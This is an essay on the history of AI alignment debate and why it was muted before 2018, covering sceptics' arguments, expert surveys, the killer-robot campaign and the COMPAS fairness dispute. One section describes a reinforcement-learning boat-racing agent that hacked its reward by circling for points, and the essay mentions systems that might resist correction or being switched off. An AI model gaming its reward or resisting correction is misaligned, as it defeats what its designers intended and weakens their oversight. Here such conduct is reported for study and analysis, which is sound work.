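Ng also told a conference in January 2015 that the worst case was widespread unemployment (InformationWeek, *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work*, 2015). He repeated both points in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the day of AlphaGo's first win against Lee Sedol. According to Fortune (2016), he added that he did not object to people starting committees on killer robots, but did not want to be on one. A reporter who asked Ng about dangerous machines therefore got a story about jobs, which newspapers already liked to print.

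Rodney Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In November 2014 he wrote an essay telling readers to relax, which Robohub reprinted as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) quotes its central claim, that it is a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Deep learning had taught machines to tell whether a picture shows a cat, or whether a part in a jet engine is about to fail. Brooks thought people were confusing this real progress with progress towards a machine that feels and wants things.

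He explained the confusion in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) and again in a 2017 magazine essay, which he discussed on the podcast Econlib (2018). In the later essay, he gives the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can describe the photograph can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. A program that produces the same caption may be unable to do either. People see a program's performance and assume it has the competence that a person who performed as well would have.

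Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected to the idea that a clever computer would have its own will. In a December 2014 essay, which the blog The Dragon's Tales (2014) copied, he wrote that the popular fear equates intelligence with autonomy. A computer will no more start pursuing its own purposes than a calculator will start making its own calculations. He was less dismissive about the long run. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years, but not urgent, since the systems of the time routinely failed an eighth-grade science test. (His own institute's program passed one in 2019.)

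Brooks and Etzioni answered the films well, but they did not answer Stuart Russell's point about objectives that leave something out, which applies to a tool as much as to a machine with a will of its own. Newspapers had mostly reported the fear of evil robots, and the sceptics responded to that coverage. Motherboard then presented Brooks's essay as a decisive rebuttal of the fear that a robot would want to destroy people. Readers could follow the whole exchange without learning what worried Russell.

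### A boat race with the wrong reward

By the end of 2016, OpenAI had an example of an alignment problem in a narrow tool. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Dario Amodei, who had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Jack Clark described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. The program learned by reinforcement, which means it tried actions, received a numerical reward, and adjusted its behaviour to get more.

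People who play *CoastRunners* try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing.

The program found a lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It steered in a circle and timed its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish.

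This was the right choice by the standard the researchers had set. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the course takes 100 seconds and has 40 targets worth 10 points each. A boat that hits them all scores 400. If circling the lagoon once takes six seconds and earns 30 points, a boat can complete 16 circles in the same time and score 480. A more capable learning program would discover this strategy sooner.

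DeepMind (2020) explained the mistake as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding a program for steps towards a goal because the goal itself is hard to reach by trial and error. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives every position *s* a number Φ(*s*), higher for positions nearer the finish, and rewards a move from *s* to *s*′ with Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). (Designers usually also discount later rewards, which complicates the formula a little.) A boat that circles back to where it began would then earn nothing overall, because its gains and losses cancel out, whereas in *CoastRunners* it earned points for three targets on every circle.

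The program had no will, no malice and no knowledge of anything outside the game, yet it learned to do something its designers did not want. So "nothing to align" was false even for narrow systems. But Brooks could fairly have replied that nobody was in danger. The researchers could see at once what had gone wrong, and they could change the reward without resistance from the program. Clark and Amodei themselves called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game. Russell and his critics disagreed about whether it would stay harmless in a more capable system, and this example could not settle that disagreement.

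The example counts more strongly against Ng's second claim. Clark and Amodei suggested letting the program imitate people who finish the race, having people rate its attempts, or training it on many racing games so that it learns their usual goal. They expected these methods to have faults too. A program trained on games with little penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as unimportant where it matters a great deal. Still, researchers could start working on these problems immediately.

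Etzioni had done something similar in 1994, when he and Daniel Weld published a paper about how a software agent could carry out orders without causing harm along the way. A commenter in the forum thread *Etzioni* described it as one of the most-read mainstream papers on long-term AI safety, although it was not about superintelligence. Etzioni objected to a particular story about the future, but he had taken badly specified goals seriously twenty years before most people.

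### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Ng and Etzioni had both considered loss of control with other researchers before they spoke about it to the press. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists them among the 25 members of a panel that Eric Horvitz set up in 2008, when he was the association's president. Ng later said he would avoid roughly this kind of committee.

The members talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar in February 2009. One group discussed fears the public had learned from science fiction, another dealt with shorter-term problems such as privacy and malicious software, and a third with ethics and law. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the findings that August. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, the singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent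 systems".

Horvitz and Selman gave few reasons for this besides the pace of the field. They contrasted their meeting with one biologists held at Asilomar in 1975, when scientists had just learned to modify genes and had halted some experiments while they considered the risks. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and many of its researchers found the pace disappointing.

The panel still thought it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to avoid unexpected results. That research overlaps with alignment. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, to help people work out how likely one was. But the group also recommended turning attention to shorter-term challenges and telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, which was a little premature if the likelihood still had to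 be worked out.

Horvitz later founded a longer project modeled on the panel, and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces it back to the 2008–09 meetings. The project's first report, written by a group that included Brooks and Etzioni, came out in September 2016 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Seven years of progress, including the arrival of deep learning, had not changed the official view very much.

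### What Etzioni's poll measured

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the message quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never.

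Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline to the effect that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon, so more than nine in ten fellows saw nothing to worry about.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the field's most prominent worriers as unconcerned. Bostrom also thought that advanced AI might well take longer to arrive than most surveys suggested. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same answers would have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence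 inevitable.

Müller and Bostrom had already asked about harm in a 2012 and 2013 survey of four groups of experts, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One group was the hundred most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of those who replied from this group saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would be, on balance, bad or extremely bad for humanity. However, only 29 of the hundred replied, and people who find the subject interesting are probably more likely to answer questions about it.

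The more important disagreement is over what follows if advanced AI is far off. Dafoe and Russell said that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change. They also recalled that on 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, then perhaps the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Eminent experts can be badly wrong about when something will happen, though many have also been right to dismiss ideas.

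Russell expanded this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and adapted part of the book for *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting forty-nine years to start work on stopping it. He thought Ng's comparison failed because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies were spending enormous sums to make machines more capable.

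Etzioni replied to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November 2016. He said that he disagreed with them on many details and that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He defended his article for contributing data, but did not explain why 25 years should be the horizon.

### What researchers answered in confidence

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a much larger survey from that same spring. Researchers at Oxford, Yale and AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, the two main meetings in machine learning. Of these 1,634 people, 352 (21 per cent) replied. Replies were confidential, and the invitation did not mention the subject, which reduced the risk that only worried people would answer.

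Grace and colleagues showed some of the respondents an excerpt from Russell's November 2014 comment and asked whether the problem it described was important. Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem, and 19 per cent said it was real but not important. Another 31 per cent called it moderately important, 34 per cent important, and 5 per cent among the most important in the field. In total, 70 per cent considered it at least moderately important.

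The answers to the next question were closer to Ng's view. When asked how valuable it was to work on Russell's problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 63 per cent of respondents said less valuable or much less valuable. Only about 8 per cent said it was more valuable.

Forty-seven per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, 41 per cent about the same and 11 per cent less. The definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so somebody who only wanted more transparent software could have answered "more".

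Two features of the survey may have increased the concern it recorded. Respondents saw Russell's argument without a rebuttal, and several of the researchers who ran the survey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Those who did not reply had more citations on average than those who did, about 4,500 against 2,700, and had been in the field longer. Grace and colleagues considered such differences small, but reporters usually call senior, highly cited scientists.

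The respondents' forecasts can be used to quantify Russell's point about lead time. Taken together, they gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, and a 50 per cent chance within 45. Suppose that making such machines safe takes 20 years of work. Somebody who started in 2016 would have had a more than 10 per cent chance of finishing too late, rising to 50 per cent if they had waited 25 years. A distant median date is therefore a poor reason to wait, provided that early work helps. Ng denied that it would, and the 63 per cent may have shared his doubt.

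AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The table compares the first round with the third, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

| Question | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is important or very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
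| Society should give safety research more priority | 47% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

The published wording of one answer was "an important problem" in 2016 and "a very important problem" in 2023, so the growth in the first row may be somewhat larger than it looks. The 2023 survey also had a much bigger sample, with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, though only 15 per cent of those invited took part. Respondents in 2023 still did not generally think that working on Russell's problem was more valuable than working on other problems.

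The results of the December 2024 survey round came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports 1,580 usable replies, a response rate of 10 per cent and a forecast of 2042. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in this sample, because those companies now publish less.

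### The cost of speaking

A less flattering explanation for the limited debate about alignment before 2018 is that researchers may have had doubts about the machines they were building but kept them private because discussing human-level AI at all was embarrassing. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, note that academics wrote little about the subject for many years, though Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines might take control.

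The failed promises of earlier decades had made researchers wary of bold claims. John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* in 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear that people would see them as wild-eyed dreamers. Researchers with that fear were unlikely to tell a newspaper that AI might escape human control.

Science fiction reinforced researchers' view that there was no live problem. AAAI's published instructions to its 2008 panel began with films about machines running out of control, and asked the members to consider "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. Many researchers thought of the subject as something to calm the public about. In *Remarks on AI* (Rus, 2017), Daniela Rus, who ran the MIT laboratory that Brooks had once led, said that part of her job was to understand people's fears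 and give them some perspective, starting with the fact that AI is "just a tool". Researchers seem to have overestimated how much fear they faced, given that Garvey and Maskal did not find the press hostile to AI.

The people who raised the alarm were also mostly outsiders. Hawking was a physicist, Bostrom a philosopher and Musk a businessman, while Yudkowsky was self-taught. Brooks complained in his 2014 essay about high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI". Etzioni's 2016 article went further, quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. This was a single remark, but a young researcher who read it would have learned how one senior colleague talked about people with Bostrom's concerns.

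Some writers have treated the sceptics' views as a kind of disorder. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares doubt about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for its root causes and suggests ways to reduce it. A commenter in the thread about Etzioni's essay concluded that it "must be motivated cognition". Ng, who worked for an AI company, and Brooks, who sold robots, may have believed what suited them. But this accusation is nearly impossible to disprove, and it could equally apply to people whose salaries depended on donors who feared superintelligence. Brooks was also telling potential customers that machines were much less clever than they looked, which was unlikely to help him sell robots.

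### Doubt or caution

Confidential answers are the best way to tell caution from sincere doubt, because they don't put anyone's reputation at risk. If caution had been the main reason for silence, researchers should have sounded much more worried in private. In some ways they did. The typical respondent in 2016 saw a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, which hardly anyone would have guessed from Ng's interviews. But the doubts were sincere too, since the AAAI fellows said anonymously that superintelligence was a long way off, and most of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought Russell's problem was less worth working on at the time than others.

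The later rounds complicate this explanation because interest in safety grew while the forecast for human-level machines hardly moved. If researchers had neglected safety because such machines were distant, their interest should have grown as the forecast moved closer. From 2016 to 2022, the share who wanted more safety research rose from 47 per cent to nearly 70, while the forecast moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the following year, the forecast moved 13 years earlier and the share barely changed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine learning researchers, had already put the share at 68 per cent, although it cautions that the definitions differed.

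So distance cannot have been the whole reason for the low figure in 2016. The subject may have become more respectable once well-known researchers took it up, which would fit the theory of professional caution. Or researchers may have seen more systems behave in unintended ways. The surveys do not show which explanation is right, and "safety" covers enough kinds of research that both could be.

People also spoke up quickly once it became easier to do so. Nearly 7,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's mild open letter in 2015. That year Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed prominent researchers who had voiced concern about superintelligence, in reply to a writer who had listed sceptics. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, thought the two camps differed less than their tone suggested, since both wanted a few clever people to start on the problem and neither wanted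 to panic or ban research. Ng's remark about committees fits this description fairly well, although he did not want to take part himself.

The 2016 answers suggest a simpler reason for much of the silence. When asked about Russell's argument, 70 per cent thought the problem at least moderately important, and 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33 per cent must have held both views. A researcher who did had no particular reason to raise the subject with reporters, and was not hiding anything by leaving it out.

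## Third view: values were debated under other names

People who hold a third view say the public argued about the values of AI a good deal before 2018, in disputes over biased software, privacy and killer robots. They say the debate looks small only to somebody searching for the alignment community's vocabulary. They therefore reject the assumption, shared by both explanations so far, that hardly anyone was debating those values.

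### What the press called ethics

Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020) provide the best count, in *AI in the headlines*. On 11 October 2018 they searched a database of English-language news for articles since January 2013 that used a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" within two words of one such as "ethics" or "moral". They removed duplicates, broadcast transcripts, articles about fiction and articles that barely touched on the subject, then recorded every ethical issue raised in each of the remaining 254.

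Prejudice was the most common issue, with 57 mentions, followed by privacy with 55, transparency with 45 and job losses with 39. Weapons had 29. The issues in the top ten closest to alignment were "embedding ethics in AI", with 24 mentions, and "safety", with 19. Together they made up about 8 per cent of the 563 mentions of all issues.

The timing of the articles fits the third view poorly. Only 125 of them appeared before 2018, none in 2013, and 129 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2018. Chuan and colleagues found a similar jump in coverage of ethics between 2017 and 2018. Ouchchy and colleagues suspected that part of the increase came from the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. They also thought that events such as a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot had done more than academic debate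 to worry the public.

Most of the articles were even-handed (173 had a balanced or neutral tone), but few went into much depth. Only 28 mentioned any ethical theory or set of principles, and seven of those mentions were of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The articles mentioned prejudice 57 times but made only three recommendations about bias. Ouchchy and colleagues called the coverage realistic but shallow, and suggested that its writers did not know enough about AI or ethics. Their university, NC State, was more positive in *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020), which says reporters were doing a good job, with room for improvement.

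The search probably missed a lot. It found nothing from 2013, although an international campaign against killer robots began that April and reporters covered it. An article can discuss killer robots without using the word "ethics", or a biased algorithm without using "artificial intelligence". *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*, which used software to analyse critical press articles, found two separate vocabularies. Criticism of "algorithms" focused on bias, discrimination, surveillance and censorship, while criticism of "robots" and "AI" focused on the possible loss of control over machines and possible threats to people's safety or the economy. Counting only articles about "AI" will therefore underestimate how much the press wrote about bias.

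### Killer robots, 2012 to 2015

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report on future weapons that would choose and fire on targets without human intervention. *Ban Killer Robots Before It's Too Late* (2012), Human Rights Watch's announcement of the report, argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians. It also argued that the law would be less of a deterrent because it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what the weapons did.

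Seven organisations had met in New York that October to form a coalition, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Launch*. They launched it in London on 23 April 2013. The launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them. The campaigners brought a "friendly" robot to Parliament Square to give orders to passers-by. IBTimes UK's *Global Campaign To Stop Killer Robots Launched In London* quotes Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, asking whether people really wanted to "delegate the right to take a human life to a machine".

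Joseph Weizenbaum had made the same kind of objection to computer judges in 1976. The campaign was plainly about values, and governments noticed it. Human Rights Watch's *Arms* (2013) noted that Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, was due to report on lethal robots to the Human Rights Council within weeks of the launch. Diplomats held their first talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2014. That August, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2014) claimed that the issue had "vaulted to the top of the global disarmament and human rights agenda". Human Rights Watch was judging its own campaign, but alignment was not on any diplomatic agenda.

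AI researchers joined the debate on 28 July 2015, with an open letter released at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute organised it. EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015) reproduces the opening, which gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. The letter's definition of autonomous weapons excludes cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. The letter said autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and asked for a ban on offensive ones "beyond meaningful human control".

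More people were evidently willing to sign a letter about weapons that might exist in a few years than a general request for research. The Future of Life Institute's January letter on robust and beneficial AI had nearly 7,000 signatures by the end of the year. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that the weapons letter had more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 from other people by 29 July. The institute eventually counted 20,171, including 2,981 from researchers (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

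Many of the same people signed both letters. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists the centre's co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price among the signatories, along with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Russell, who advised the centre. But the weapons letter was about a different danger, an arms race that would make these weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. Its signatories feared what the weapons' owners would intend, and a quadcopter that kills exactly the people its owner described is perfectly aligned with that owner's intentions.

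### A risk score in Broward County

The best-known dispute about bias began on 23 May 2016, when the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published an article about COMPAS, a program that courts used to predict whether defendants would commit more crimes. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, calculated the scores from 137 questions that either defendants answered or officials answered from criminal records. The questions covered friends, family and attitudes, but not race.

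ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opens with two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a risk-scoring program rated her a high risk. Vernon Prater, who was 41, white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, got a low rating. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

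The scores affected how long people spent in prison. In Wisconsin, the prosecutor and defence had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw Zilly's score, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. The program's co-creator later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

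Two cases are too few to judge a program by, so ProPublica obtained the scores given to over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The table shows the results, with scores of 5 to 10 counted as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
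| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk rating | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of those who reoffended but had a lower-risk rating | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Black defendants were also 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a higher score after ProPublica adjusted for criminal history, reoffending, age and gender.

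Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique based on the second row. A higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, since roughly 60 per cent of the people who received one in each group went on to reoffend. The company said the difference in errors was to be expected from an unbiased score when one group reoffends more often, and accused ProPublica of ignoring the difference in reoffending rates. ProPublica denied this in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*.

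Even ProPublica confused these percentages. In its reply to Northpointe, it wrote that 45 per cent of black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified. But its own counts show that about 37 per cent of those rated higher risk did not reoffend. The 45 per cent is the share of black defendants who had been rated higher risk among those who did not reoffend (805 of 1,795).

### Why both sides could be right

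Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, showed that the two findings are compatible. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected them with an identity, an equation that is true of any such score:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
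- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score rates high risk.

The equation can be worked out by counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, 500 people reoffend, and 60 per cent of them, or 300, are rated high risk. Because the PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone rated high risk. The high-risk group therefore has 500 people, 200 of whom do not reoffend. Since 500 people in total do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40 per cent.

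In a second group of 1,000 people, the base rate is 0.3 and everything else is the same. The score rates 300 people high risk, including 180 of the 300 who reoffend. The other 120 are false positives, or 17 per cent of the 700 people who do not reoffend. The score treats the two groups the same by Northpointe's standard, but someone who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high risk in the first group.

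The identity fits the Broward figures well. Using the base rates, predictive values and false negative rates in the table, it gives false positive rates of about 44 per cent for black defendants and 23 per cent for white ones. Most of the gap comes from the base rates. With a positive predictive value of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.38 for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 41 and 25 per cent.

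Making false positive rates equal means giving up something else. In the invented example, the first group's rate would fall to 17 per cent if the score missed 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. The score could reach the same rate while still catching 60 per cent of them if its PPV for that group rose to 0.78, but that would take a much better predictor, and "high risk" would then mean different things for different groups. Only equal base rates or perfect predictions would avoid the conflict.

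By the end of 2016 four groups of researchers had independently reached this conclusion, as ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported. Chouldechova had also changed how COMPAS scores were interpreted so that the errors were equally common for both races. The share of defendants with a high rating who reoffended then stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants but rose from 63 to 69 per cent for black defendants.

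Choosing which error to equalise is a value judgement. A judge wants a rating to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly rated high risk. Future victims have most to lose from missed reoffenders. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The rating's purpose also matters. If a high rating brings extra help rather than a longer sentence, a false positive may benefit the defendant. On a *Washington Post* blog, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) similarly found "a subtle ethical question" beneath the technical argument.

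The identity also takes the base rate as given, but ProPublica's data recorded new charges, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest black people than white people for the same behaviour, the base rates exaggerate the difference in reoffending, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both races may still be unfair.

### Workshops, principles and a partnership

The dispute helped to establish the field of algorithmic fairness, which studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with increasing interest in this research. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt had already organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014, alongside the NIPS conference in Montreal. It became annual and led to a separate conference in New York in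 February 2018. Most AI researchers were still working on other things. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) found that papers with ethics-related words in their titles had grown more common at AI conferences since 2015 but remained few.

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, which would study good practice and discuss it with the public. Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel of 2008–09, was one of its first two chairs. Ouchchy and colleagues cite it as an example of the self-regulation that technology companies preferred to laws.

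The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional association, published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* that December. Its title included the word "aligned", and its chapters covered how to embed human values in autonomous systems and how to make superintelligence safe, as well as personal data, weapons and economic effects. Ouchchy and colleagues quote a 2017 press release about this IEEE initiative as media coverage of transparency, so the institutions were supplying some of the ethics coverage themselves, much as companies supplied stories about products.

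These bodies are some of the best evidence for the third view. Engineers and companies were discussing values in public by 2016, and they sometimes discussed bias and superintelligence together. The Asilomar Principles of January 2017 also included both concerns.

### One problem or two

Critics of the third view distinguish these debates from alignment. They say disputes about fairness concern how people use tools, while alignment concerns the goals a system itself pursues. COMPAS turned questionnaire answers into a risk score. It did not plan or act, and it had no goal that would lead it to resist being switched off, so Broward County officials could have stopped using it if they had wanted to.

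Brian Christian treats fairness and alignment as one problem in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which draws on many interviews with researchers. The first part includes the story of Julia Angwin, who led ProPublica's investigation. The second is about systems that learn from rewards, and the third is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, and about the risk to humanity's future. Christian traces both a biased classifier and a game-playing system given the wrong reward to a gap between what people wanted and what they specified or put in the data.

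ProPublica's own article contains good evidence for this. In it, Mark Boessenecker, a California judge, said that a man who had molested a child every day for a year might get a low risk score because he had a job, while a drunk man would look risky because he was homeless. The score measures something easier to record than the danger the judge cares about. The designers of the boat-racing program made a similar mistake when they rewarded points instead of finishing the race.

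The fairness debate also showed that people can disagree about which values a system should pursue, a problem that the usual definition of alignment hides. Making a system pursue the values people intend is hard even when they agree. In Broward County they disagreed, so even if the program had followed its instructions perfectly, somebody would still have had to decide which errors mattered most. The simplest version of Russell's robot, which learns what a human wants by watching, avoids this problem because it has only one human to watch.

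Both problems involve people choosing an objective, but alignment also involves systems becoming capable enough to resist correction. That possibility worried Wiener, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and it is almost entirely missing from the controversies over COMPAS and killer robots. Christian's book joined the two debates, but it appeared only in 2020. Very few readers of *Machine Bias* in 2016 would have thought they were reading about alignment.

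### How the near-term and long-term camps divided

By 2016 people who worried about AI had begun to split into a near-term camp, concerned with bias, privacy and surveillance, and a long-term camp, concerned with superintelligence. The split was partly accidental, because the two camps came from different fields. Fairness researchers tended to come from law, statistics and the social sciences, and could study real defendants and existing discrimination law. The alignment community had grown out of philosophy, decision theory and online forums, and studied machines that did not yet exist. Institutions also encouraged the split. The AAAI panel had assigned shorter-term problems and fears of losing control to separate groups, and the research priorities of 2015 had separate headings for the short and long term.

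Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" (*The New York Times*, June 2016) that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from systems that were already making inequality worse. She suggested that this worry appealed to affluent white men because they had less to fear from those systems. Later critics were harsher. *An Alien in the Newsroom* quotes Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who in 2024 called utopian and apocalyptic stories about AI "two sides of the same coin". They accused the people telling these stories of diverting money to an imagined future and discouraging the public from examining the harm that AI companies were doing.

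People in the long-term camp argued that bias already had its own researchers and journalists, so an extra person could do more good on a neglected problem with higher stakes. They seldom said that bias was unimportant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned fairness and privacy with approval but left them to others. Farquhar's definition of AI safety spending would also have left out a fairness workshop. A fairness researcher might well have seen this definition of safety as a judgement about whose safety mattered.

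Before 2018, both camps were competing for a small amount of space in the press. The charge of distraction is weak for those years, as it was when sceptical AI researchers made it, because newspapers seldom mentioned loss of control. Researchers later tested experimentally whether one concern displaces the other. The long-term camp's claim that bias was already getting enough attention is hardly better supported, since Ouchchy and colleagues' sample includes only 125 articles from before 2018.

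## How attention to alignment grew from 2018 to 2026

AI's harms became a regular news subject in 2018, several years before alignment did. That March, reporters revealed how Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data, and a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Brantner and Saurwein studied Austrian news from 1991 to 2018, and about 40 per cent of the mentions of AI they found were from 2018, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024).

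### Scandals, principles and the first alignment teams, 2018 to 2022

Companies responded to the scandals with lists of principles. In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, Google published a list that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. In 2019, the ethicists Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68 and privacy in 47. The researchers grouped the contents under eleven principles, which did not include alignment.

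In December 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. A month later the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm. Like the COMPAS story, both scandals were about people misusing or misjudging a system.

Meanwhile, a few laboratories, including OpenAI and DeepMind, were building up alignment teams. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a company devoted to AI safety.

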